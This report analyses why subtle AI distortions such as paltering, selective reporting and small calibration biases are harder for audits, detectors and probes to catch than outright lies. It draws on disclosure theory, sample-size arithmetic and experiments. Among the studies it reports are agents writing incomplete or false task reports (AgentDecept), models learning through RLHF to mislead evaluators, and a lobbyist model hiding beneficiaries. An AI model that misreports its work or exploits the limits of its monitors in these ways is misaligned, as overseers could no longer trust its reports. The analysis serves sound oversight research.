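This works only under fairly demanding conditions. *Quality Disclosure and Certification Theory and Practice* (2024), a survey of the economic research, lists eight assumptions, including that disclosure is free, that sellers know their own quality and that buyers reason correctly about silence. It can also fail if buyers are inattentive or do not understand what a seller discloses. Restaurants, for example, have not usually published their hygiene reports until regulators required it.

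Milgrom's proof also requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that in several earlier models, full disclosure fails when nobody else knows how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that there is no more. A reader who doesn't know whether four trials were run or 20 cannot count the missing ones as failures.

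Silence is also hard to interpret when the source might not know the answer. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) lists this among the reasons disclosure is incomplete, along with the cost of disclosing. Suppose a source has no information on the side effects of 70 drugs out of 100, reassuring information on 20 and alarming information on 10. If it shares only the reassuring information, it is silent about 80 drugs, including the 10 it has alarming information on. For any drug it doesn't mention, the chance that it is hiding bad news is therefore 12.5%. If readers knew the source had information on every drug, silence would always mean bad news.

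Another condition concerns what the reader can do with the answer. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies readers who have a limited set of actions, so they cannot adjust what they do to every small change in belief. Suppose a drug has a 40%, 60% or 80% chance of helping a patient, each equally likely, and a doctor will prescribe it if the chance is at least 50%. If sellers always say "between 40% and 80%", the doctor estimates the chance at 60%, the average, and always prescribes the drug. Sellers of the two better drugs gain nothing by being more precise, and their vagueness allows the 40% drug to be prescribed too.

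All of these models assume that the informed party has a motive, which a predictor without goals lacks. Grossman's seller reveals the number of apples because buyers' suspicion would otherwise cost him money, but suspicion gives the predictor no reason to disclose anything. Without a motive to consider, its readers also don't know which way to correct for bias. A judge can guess that a prosecutor's omissions favour conviction, whereas a system that selects by salience might overstate the benefits of one drug and the dangers of another.

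Developers could face the pressure instead, since they want customers to trust the system. *Bayesian Persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2022) asked whether Kamenica and Gentzkow's model could help people learn from a persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that the model might not fit, because developers choose an AI's reward and can heavily penalise it for withholding information. He thought getting a truthful answer was the bigger challenge, and the model assumes truthfulness. But he also thought it would usually be impossible in practice to define every possible state of the world in advance. Without such a list, it is hard to recognise omissions well enough to penalise them.

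Compulsory disclosure can also discourage investigation. The survey of disclosure research gives the example of a drug company that must publish everything it finds about side effects, and so runs fewer studies of them. A rule that an AI system must report everything it infers could similarly give its developers a reason to have it infer less.

### How many cases it takes to find a bias

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether events really happen half the time when a system gives them a 50% chance. The auditor collects forecasts of 50%, waits to see what happens, and raises the alarm if the proportion is too far from half. The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power. This means that an unbiased system would set off a false alarm 5% of the time, and a system with a bias of the size in question would set off the alarm 80% of the time. For forecasts near 50%, the number of cases the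 auditor needs is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

Here, d is the size of the bias, 0.25 is the variance of an event with a 50% chance, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for this significance and power.

| True frequency of events given 50% | Bias | Resolved cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 points | About 22 |
| 60% | 10 points | About 200 |
| 55% | 5 points | About 780 |
| 52% | 2 points | About 4,900 |
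| 51% | 1 point | About 20,000 |

Halving a bias quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it, so a bias 15 times smaller takes 225 times as many. An auditor who can check 100 forecasts a year against outcomes would find a 30-point bias within a few months but would need 49 years to find a 2-point one, and the developers would have replaced the system many times by then.

The average Brier score penalty for a biased forecast also grows with the square of the bias. A forecast of 50% scores 0.09 worse on average than the correct forecast if the true chance is 80%, but only 0.0004 worse if the true chance is 52%. Training on such a score therefore gives a model little incentive to remove a 2-point bias, especially if its limited capacity is needed to reduce larger errors elsewhere.

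These calculations assume that the auditor knows which forecasts to test. Suppose the 2-point bias affects only questions about drugs from one company, which make up one in 20 of the forecasts. Averaged over all the forecasts, the bias is 0.1 points, and an auditor who pooled them would need about two million cases to detect it. An auditor who suspected a bias about that company's drugs could test those forecasts alone and would need only 4,900. If forecasts about another company's drugs were equally common and 2 points off in the opposite direction, the two biases would cancel out, and no amount of pooled data would reveal either one.

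Testing many categories for bias can also produce false alarms. An auditor who tested 100 categories separately at 5% significance would expect about five, even if the system were unbiased.

The formula also holds only if the cases are independent. If forecasts come in groups of 50 about the same disease, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the auditor needs about six times as many forecasts, or roughly 29,000 to detect a 2-point bias. One unexpected discovery about a disease could make many forecasts look biased at once, or hide a bias in all of them.

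Small biases are easier to find when the stated probability is close to zero, but they can also matter more there. If a system reports a 1% risk when the true risk is 2%, it understates the danger by half. An auditor would need about 1,000 cases to find this, and the harm would occur in around 20 of them.

More experience of a system's habits is not always better for its users. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) studies a version of the prosecutor's example in which the judge must infer what the investigation's results mean from a finite sample of past cases. For every starting probability between zero and one, some finite sample size is best for the judge, and at that size the prosecutor does best by choosing the most informative investigation. This result depends on the prosecutor adapting to the judge, so it gives little reassurance to users of a system that does not adapt.

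### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Instead of waiting for outcomes, an auditor could run a detector on each answer. Suppose that 1 answer in 200 misleads its readers, and that the detector flags 90% of the misleading answers and 5% of the others. For 10,000 answers, it would give:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading answers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other answers | About 498 | About 9,452 | 9,950 |

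Of roughly 543 alarms, 45 are correct, or about 8%. If a specialist needs half an hour to check each alarm, finding one misleading answer takes about six hours. People who see 11 false alarms for every correct one may well stop checking.

On a test set with equal numbers of misleading and other answers, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The share is lower in actual use only because misleading answers are much rarer there. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use for judging how reliable the alarms are unless it comes with the proportion of misleading answers in the test.

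Catching more of the misleading answers barely helps. Even if a detector flagged all 50, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct, the original detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.45% instead of 5%. Subtle distortions make this harder because they look like ordinary brief answers. If the detector flagged only 20% of them at the same 5% false-alarm rate, only 2% of its alarms would be correct.

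A second detector could help if it made different mistakes. If it had the same error rates but erred independently of the first, about 62% of the answers that both flagged would be misleading. If it made exactly the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 8%. Two detectors trained on similar examples would probably fall in between.

The first detector could still be a reasonable way to decide which answers deserve a closer look. An answer it flags is about 17 times as likely to be misleading as a typical one, and only about 1 in 1,900 of the answers it doesn't flag is misleading. But the detector would be a poor basis for accusing a system of bias.

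The same caution applies to the four positive trials. Four trials drawn at random would all be positive 1.4% of the time, but this does not mean that the chance of an innocent explanation is 1.4%. Suppose a system summarises many drugs, each with eight positive trials out of 20, and deliberately picks only positive trials for 1 summary in 200, choosing at random for the others. Only about 26% of the summaries with four positive trials would then come from deliberate selection, and the rest from chance.

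### The signals that are missing

Subtle distortions often have none of the things an investigator can look for in a lie: a false sentence, evidence that contradicts it, and signs that the speaker knew better.

| Kind of answer | Does it contain a false sentence? | Does a sentence conflict with the system's internal information? |
|---|---|---|
| Overt deception | Yes | Yes |
| Slight miscalibration | No | Usually not |
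| Selection among true facts | No | No |
| Framing | No | No |
| Overgeneralisation | Possibly, but not a plainly false one | Only if the system has learned the limits of the evidence |
| Withheld knowledge | Only if the answer states that the system has no estimate | Only if the answer states that the system has no estimate |

In the drug example, the four trials in the answer give a misleading picture of all 20. A fact-checker can confirm what the answer says by reading four papers, but has to find and read all 20 to see what is wrong. For a real drug, nobody may have a complete list of trials. The work needed to check an answer therefore depends on how much evidence it leaves out rather than on its length.

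Often there is no known truth to compare an answer with. A rain forecast can be checked the next day, but a claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy might take decades to settle. The ideal comparison for Scientist AI is the Bayesian posterior, which nobody can calculate for most questions. Someone who could calculate that the evidence supports 68% would know that an answer of 70% was slightly too high, but they wouldn't need the AI's answer.

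Researchers can sometimes examine a system with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the system's internal activity to detect a property such as "this statement is false". A perfect probe would correctly show that the system internally represents each of the four sentences about the trials as true. To detect the selection, researchers would have to probe for the system's estimate of whether the drug works and compare it with the impression the four sentences give. If the internal estimate is itself 2 points too high, that comparison would not reveal the error.

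There is also no motive for an auditor to examine. Bengio and colleagues suggest that intention can be recognised statistically, because a system that aims at an outcome reliably produces results that aimless behaviour almost never would. Ten summaries of ten drugs with the same trial record, each citing four positive trials, would fit this description, since the chance of getting all ten from random draws is about 4 in 10 billion billion. An auditor with the complete trial lists would know that something was selecting the positive trials, but it could as easily be their salience as a goal. A 2-point bias would not stand out, since almost any imperfect predictor is slightly off in some direction.

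### How small biases add up

A small bias becomes important when it affects many people. Suppose a million people ask about a drug, and the system says it is 2 percentage points more likely to work than it really is. Each person will take the drug if the stated chance is above a personal threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The bias changes the decisions of 2% of them, or 20,000 people. If the drug seriously harms one user in 1,000, about 20 more people suffer that harm, and none of them could tell that a 2-point error was responsible.

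Most of the 20,000 people lost little by deciding wrongly, however, because their decisions were close. If the harm from a wrong decision is the distance between a person's threshold and the true probability, the average harm across everyone who asks is d²/2, where d is the bias. This is 0.0002 for a 2-point bias and 0.18, or 900 times as much, for a lie that moves people by 60 points. By this measure, a 2-point bias in answers to a million people does about as much harm as telling the lie to 1,100.

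Pooling people's judgements tends to cancel their independent errors, but not a bias they share. If 100 doctors each misjudge a drug by about 10 points in random directions, the average of their estimates will typically be off by about 1 point. If they all consulted a system with a 2-point bias and each moved by the full 2 points, the average would also move by 2 points, however many doctors took part.

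The errors can also build up within one person's reasoning. Suppose someone who thinks a drug has a 50% chance of working asks ten questions about it, and each answer should leave that belief unchanged. If each answer instead raises the odds by about 8%, the first moves the belief to 52%, and all ten together move it to 69%. An auditor who examined the answers separately would find ten small errors, each well within the range of normal imprecision.

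### When an outright lie is harder to find

Overt deception is usually easier to detect than subtle distortion, but only if someone examines the lie. Suppose a system answers a million questions and lies once, about whether a laboratory's containment has failed. An auditor who checks 10,000 answers at random has a 1% chance of sampling the lie. A 2-point bias in every answer would appear in any sample, and a few thousand cases with known outcomes would probably reveal it.

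A single lie in a million answers would have no visible effect on calibration. A detector that flags 5% of honest answers would raise about 50,000 false alarms, making the lie hard to find even if it were flagged too. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be about 100 alarms to check. If the system lied only in circumstances that never came up in testing, a larger test of the same kind would not help.

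A single false reassurance could do more harm than a slight bias across all the other answers. The safety argument for Scientist AI would not cover a disaster that one such answer could cause, unless causing it required a very large error. An auditor who happened to examine the answer might quickly prove it false, but nothing in the system's overall record would lead them to it.

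## Experiments with human readers

An auditor may be able to check an answer against known outcomes or a complete list of trials, but ordinary readers usually have only the answer and their own judgement. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people do in that position, first with people lying to each other and more recently with text from AI systems. Few of the experiments compare outright lies with misleading truths. Most of the AI experiments used systems instructed or trained to persuade, so their results apply only partly to a predictor without goals.

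### Telling lies from truths

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 papers and reports in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages, half of them lies. The messages lasted about 52 seconds and usually had both picture and sound. The judges didn't know the speakers and had no training, lie detectors or other aids.

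When people had to choose between "lie" and "truth", they were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores for different groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%. On average, people recognised 61% of truths but only 48% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

Bond and DePaulo point out that people can tell lies from truths to some extent, and that this effect is larger than about 60% of the effects social psychologists have measured. But the ability doesn't help much with any single statement, because when a judge called a message a lie, it was a lie only 56% of the time.

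Groups that caught more of the lies also tended to reject more of the truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths. Making readers more suspicious might therefore lead them to reject more true statements as well as more false ones.

The proportion of lies in these studies also matters, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data to take account of it. If only one statement in ten were a lie, and people recognised truths and lies at the same rates as before, they would be right about 60% of the time, but only 12% of the statements they called lies would be lies.

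People may also look for the wrong signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) combined studies of 66 behavioural cues and found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence. Fluent text from an AI system gives little impression of incompetence, even when it is inaccurate. Even a perfect lie detector would also miss errors that involve no deception.

### A lie and a palter in the same negotiation

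Rogers and colleagues compared lying with paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In a face-to-face negotiation, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. The students earned a larger bonus for selling at a higher price.

Each buyer secretly worked for the experimenters and represented a housing company, but planned to use the land commercially. The students had instructions to ask about the planned use. Some buyers told the truth, and some falsely said they would build housing. Others paltered, saying things such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

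| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept | Trust in the buyer before the truth came out (1 to 7) | Buyer's honesty, as rated afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 4.8 | 2.3 |

The palter misled nearly as many sellers as the lie. Sellers who had heard a lie or a palter trusted the buyer about as much as those who had heard the truth, until the experimenters revealed the plan.

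The experiment had only about 27 sellers in each group, so it can't show that lies and palters work equally well. The prices are consistent with a lie costing the seller anything from $1.3 million less than a palter to $3.7 million more. But the effect of the palter was far too large to be due to chance.

In a later study, Rogers and colleagues paired 98 buyers with 98 sellers in an online chat. They told some of the buyers to palter and the rest to answer honestly. On a seven-point scale, the buyers in the paltering group rated their own honesty at 5.0 on average, but their sellers, once they knew the truth, rated it at 2.8. Twenty percent of the buyers told to answer honestly paltered anyway.

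People were also more willing to palter than to lie. In another study, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. Each chose between telling the truth and one misleading reply. Of those offered a lie, 55% used it, compared with 71% of those offered a true but misleading statement about how well the car had started the week before. People used the palter more often even though it gave them a 60% chance of a sale and the lie gave them 80%.

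Someone who checks only whether each sentence of an AI system's answer is true is using the standard by which the palterers, who misled with true statements, judged themselves. The sellers judged the buyers by what the buyers had led them to believe. A predictor without goals could mislead a seller who asked about the company's plans in the same way, if its data, and so its answer, were mostly about the company's past projects.

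Francesca Gino co-wrote the paltering paper, and other researchers have questioned the data in some of her other papers. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who collected the data for the paltering paper, three of her four co-authors report that she helped collect data only for a survey of executives, and the fourth did not know. None of the results above come from that survey.

### Too little suspicion of silence

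According to disclosure theory, readers can defeat selective reporting by assuming the worst about whatever is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do this. In the experiment's game, a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, unless they got repeated feedback.

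If products have quality scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and sellers withhold only scores of 1 and 2, the products with withheld scores average 1.5. A buyer who thinks silence means nothing will guess 3, which is twice as high. After buying 20 of these products and learning their quality, the buyer would probably stop making this mistake.

Readers of AI summaries seldom get that kind of feedback. Someone who reads a summary instead of the full report usually doesn't find out what the summary omitted, so they have little chance to learn how suspicious to be.

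The experiment tested omission, a subtle distortion, but did not compare it with false statements. The senders also had a reason to hide bad news, which a predictor without goals would not have. Readers who have learned from such senders to assume the worst could therefore be too pessimistic about what the predictor leaves out.

### False verdicts with explanations

AI systems can also explain their answers, which can make wrong answers more convincing. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this with 1,192 people in the United States (*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, 2024). The explanations came from GPT-3, a language model now several generations old.

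Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from 1, "definitely false", to 5, "definitely true". After each rating, the participant saw an AI verdict and could revise their answer. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw an explanation. To produce the explanations, the researchers gave GPT-3 a headline followed by "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because..." and had it complete the sentence.

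For false headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, the paper reports that a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it by a further 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They did not include that comparison in their registered plan, and the rating scale may explain part of the difference. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point when the AI agrees but down by three when it disagrees.

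People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were not either, and the explanations made them believe false headlines slightly more.

People believed false headlines about 0.35 points less when the explanation could be true without the verdict being true than when it logically supported the verdict. This suggests that some readers checked whether the reasons supported the conclusion. For true headlines, this flaw in the logic had no significant effect.

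One of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to check an explanation. The paper labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and labels the reply that black boxes are bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange. The paper describes independently checking the truth of each explanation, but this check seems to have missed the false one about matte black paint. The mistake concerns a trivia statement, so it does not affect the results for headlines.

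Every deceptive explanation in this experiment came with a false verdict. The researchers did not test subtler distortions, such as a correct verdict with a one-sided explanation or a probability that was slightly too high. But GPT-3 did not need a goal of its own to produce convincing reasons for a false claim, because it only had to continue a sentence. If Scientist AI's predictor accepted such reasons, the explanation could make a wrong probability more persuasive than the number alone.

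### Suggestions that favour one side

Writing assistants can influence people without stating anything false. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others saw GPT-3's suggestions for continuing their sentences. GPT-3 had hidden instructions to argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

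People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. A later survey found that their opinions had shifted too. Among those who wrote alone, 35% said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured it. The assistant that opposed social media shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small.

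On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the assistant also influenced the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing, so participants weren't just accepting suggestions to finish quickly.

Only 10% of the people who probably agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were one-sided, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed. About a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought that the assistant had influenced their argument. Jakesch and colleagues sorted people into these groups by asking them after the task what they had thought before it. The assistant had already shifted those answers slightly, so the groups are approximate.

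There is no agreed answer to whether social media is good for society, so it is hard to say exactly who was misled. But the two assistants moved people's views in opposite directions, so at least one group must have moved away from whichever view the evidence supports.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people in total, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. *Science Advances* published the final version, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI writing assistant's position, and most participants did not notice its bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions,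 Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, which occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text.

The researchers also told participants about the bias, either before or after the writing task, but this didn't reduce the shift at either point, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because earlier research had found that warnings and later corrections could protect people from misinformation.

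One possible reason is that people warned about a false claim know what to reject, but people warned about one-sided suggestions, such as ones favouring the death penalty, still have to think of the opposing arguments themselves. If so, showing people the other side's best arguments should work better than a general warning.

These experiments tested a subtle distortion, the selection of arguments, but neither compared it with false statements. Both used assistants with instructions to take a side, which a predictor without goals would not have. Jakesch and colleagues note that a language model can also favour one side by accident. Participants saw only the suggestions, not the instructions, so an accidental bias that produced the same suggestions should affect people in the same way. An accidental bias would probably be weaker, however, because Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a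 strong one, and 86% of the full sentences their assistants suggested supported the intended side.

### A classifier that only gives its answer

An AI system can influence people without arguing for anything. In one experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at 12 faces at a time and judged whether the group was more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased AI algorithm's answer and could change their own. The researchers told them only that the algorithm had learned to do the task.

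Participants changed their answers about 33% of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. They showed almost no bias after practising on their own, but working with the biased algorithm made their judgements more biased.

Suppose a classifier and a person disagree about 30 out of 100 groups of faces, and in every case the classifier labels the group sad and the person would not. If the person adopts the classifier's label a third of the time, they will call 10 more groups sad than they would have alone. They might not notice anything wrong, since any one of the disagreements could be an honest difference of opinion.

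Changing one's answer can be sensible. If the algorithm were right more often than the participants, they would have done better to follow it every time. But changing an answer is risky because people can't tell from a single disagreement whether the algorithm is right or biased.

This classifier is the most like a predictor without goals of the systems in these experiments, because it gave an answer and did not try to persuade anyone. But judging faces in a laboratory is much simpler than judging a medical claim, where readers might know more, care more or have time to look for other evidence.

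### Training on people's approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to give answers that people are likely to approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined how this affects people's ability to spot the model's mistakes in question answering and programming. It found that the model learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when it was wrong, although nobody had told it to mislead them.

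The researchers then replaced approval with a perfect measure of correctness. They rewarded the model for an answer only if it was right, and for a program only if it passed every test. The model became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, its explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

This result supports the proposal by Scientist AI's designers to keep readers' reactions out of training. Training on approval rewarded the model for being convincing, and the model trained on correctness showed less of this side effect. The researchers changed only the reward, so the model's original training is unlikely to explain the difference.

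A system trained only for accuracy may also explain its conclusions poorly. If it correctly gives a claim a 95% probability but its explanation leaves a reader at 50%, the reader's belief is 45 percentage points away from what the evidence supports. A company might then be tempted to train the explanations on people's approval, which could bring back the original problem.

These errors were wrong answers or programs, so someone with the correct answer or a set of tests could find them. The experiment did not include answers that were accurate but selective. It also does not show whether the model had any internal information that its wrong answers were false, so they could have been persuasive mistakes.

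### How many readers a small distortion requires

Large distortions are much easier to study. Suppose researchers randomly divide readers into two equal groups, show one group a distorted answer, and compare the two groups' average beliefs. At 5% significance and 80% power, they need about this many readers in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here, d is the size of the effect in standard deviations.

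| Effect | Readers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.4, like the palter's effect on the sellers' prices | About 8 |
| 0.2, like the opinionated assistants' effect on attitudes | About 390 |
| 0.08 | About 2,450 |
| 0.04 | About 9,800 |

Jakesch and colleagues had about 500 people in each group, so the effects they found were close to the smallest they could reliably detect. If an assistant with a fifth of the bias had a fifth of the effect, they would have needed almost 10,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. With their original sample, they would probably have missed it.

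The third row corresponds to an answer that shifts readers' beliefs by 2 percentage points, if those beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points. To compare that answer with a complete account of the evidence and with an outright lie, researchers would need more than 7,000 readers, split into three groups. They would also need an answer from a real system, since an answer written under instructions to argue for one side would probably be more biased.

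Asking people for their beliefs before and after they read the answer would reduce the number of readers needed, because it removes much of the variation between people. If the two sets of beliefs had a correlation of 0.9, about 490 readers in each group would be enough to detect the 2-point shift.

But asking beforehand can affect the result. Jakesch and colleagues decided against asking because people who have just stated an opinion may feel committed to it. Danry and colleagues asked first and set the slider for the second rating to the participant's original answer. That made it easy to leave the rating unchanged, so their experiment may have underestimated how much the AI affected people's beliefs.

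## Experiments with language models

Many of the AI systems in those experiments had instructions to take a side or training on people's approval. A base model has had neither. It is a language model that developers have trained only to predict text, not yet to follow instructions or hold conversations. It is the closest existing thing to a predictor without goals, so its mistakes are a guide to how such a predictor might mislead people.

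### Falsehoods learned from people

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance. They tested several models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues say this is expected if models learn false answers from their training text, because larger models imitate that text, including its misconceptions, more closely.

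Those scores are out of date because the models are several generations old. Researchers still use the questions, but partly for other purposes. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses *TruthfulQA* as one of the datasets for testing whether a probe can tell true statements from untrue ones. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) write in *Beyond Liars' Bench* that older benchmarks often fail to distinguish deception from a lack of knowledge. If a model answers that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model had also learned the truth.

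von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, made sure that it had. They collected about 1,500 yes-or-no questions that three newer models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. They then gave each model a short description of a character, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." The description did not include the character's beliefs about the questions or tell the model how to answer. The models gave the false answers that such a character would give.

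The researchers kept only questions on which all three models behaved this way, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it happens. Unlike a base model, these models had also received further training. But the experiment shows that a model can behave as a human simulator would, writing a false answer because a certain kind of person would write it, even though the model has learned the correct one.

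### Calibration before and after further training

Base models are much better calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared models' confidence in the meaning of an answer, regardless of wording, with how often the answer was right. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. They became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems before answering.

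A model can be well calibrated overall and still fail on questions about popular misconceptions, like those in *TruthfulQA*. Suppose a base model answers 10,000 questions, each with 80% confidence, and 100 of them concern such misconceptions. If it gets 80.6% of the ordinary questions right but only 20% of the other 100, it is right on almost exactly 80% overall. Its calibration looks perfect, but its confidence is 60 percentage points too high on the questions where people most need correcting.

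Researchers had reported by 2023 that training on human feedback can harm calibration, and newer experiments support this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with versions that their developers had further trained to follow instructions. It measured calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The further training raised accuracy by 3.7 points, but it also raised calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in a chat format, which is how most people use models, added another 2.7 points of error.

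One likely cause is how developers score models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. The paper also describes models adjusting their confidence to agree with the user.

Some of the damage that instruction training does to calibration is avoidable. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that models were overconfident after instruction training whatever data the developers had used, but that training targets slightly below 100% reduced the error with almost no loss of accuracy. The size of the problem also depends on how calibration is measured. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measured how uncertain models are while generating text, and found that instruction training improved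 this kind of calibration in most model families.

Further training can also make a model more sensitive to how people word a question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found this when it compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an older model. The chat version is therefore more likely than the base version to give different answers to two people who ask the same thing in different words.

These results matter for Scientist AI because LawZero may start by adapting an existing language model. A chat model would probably remain overconfident after being adapted. A base model would be better calibrated but would still have learned people's misconceptions.

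### The cost of training a predictor to act

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on human feedback become worse at predicting what comes next in arbitrary documents. They suggest that such models write long, coherent answers by settling on something like a plan, which rules out many continuations that a model needs to consider when predicting other people's text.

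Li and colleagues thought the trade-off might be fundamental. The calibration results from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with a trade-off, although they concern answers to questions rather than arbitrary text. Label smoothing's success suggests that developers could at least partly avoid the trade-off.

The same kind of training may also encourage models to mislead people with true statements, which is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that models paltered more often, and more harmfully, after training on human feedback. Prompting models to reason step by step also increased paltering. The finding about human feedback further supports keeping people's approval out of a predictor's training.

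### Reports that leave out what went wrong

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents report honestly on their work. The agents did everyday tasks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Spotify. Each of the 477 tasks included some pressure, such as a corrupted file, a limit on searches or a notice threatening the agent's future use. The agents could always report honestly that something had gone wrong.

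Another language model compared each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. It checked for false claims, omissions of important facts the agent already knew, and evasive wording. It did not assess the agent's intent.

| Model | Runs with a misleading report | False claims | Omissions | Evasive wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8% | 90 | 18 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.5% | 61 | 15 | 0 |
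| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.0% | 49 | 11 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 14.2% | 65 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.7% | 44 | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 6.2% | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.1% | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

About one in six of the misleading reports that the judge could classify was an omission. In one Spotify task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the songs the user had asked for but abandoned the removals after a threatening notice. It marked the task as complete and reported the additions without mentioning the removals.

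The true share of omissions could be higher, because they are harder to find than false claims, which contradict the record directly. To find an omission, the judge has to connect the user's request, what happened and what the report leaves out. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the models tested.

So models do mislead subtly without being told to. But these agents had tasks to complete, and claiming success could serve that aim. A base model has no such task, so the rates in the table are a poor estimate of how often a predictor without goals would omit something important.

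### Amendments that hide who benefits

A model can also produce misleading text on request without writing anything false. In *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024), Dogra and colleagues had a language model act as a lobbyist. They gave it a summary of a real US congressional bill and a description of a company, and it drafted amendments that would benefit the company without disclosing the benefit.

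A second model, the critic, read only the amendments and scored a list of companies by how much each would benefit. The lobbyist succeeded if the critic failed to rank first the company the lobbyist was trying to help. The researchers also checked whether the amendments would help that company, since an amendment that helped nobody would be easy to disguise. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the system repeatedly rephrased the amendments to make detection less likely.

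The lobbyist was following directions, so the experiment does not show that models hide beneficiaries unprompted. It is more useful for showing the limits of checking. An amendment can describe a tax credit accurately without naming the one company that qualifies, so a reader who checks each sentence will find no error. A base model could also learn such phrasing by imitating amendments that human lobbyists wrote.

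### How to train a probe

A language model's internal activity might contain signs of a falsehood even when its text does not. As the model processes each word or piece of a word, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A probe uses those numbers to estimate, for example, whether the model is being dishonest.

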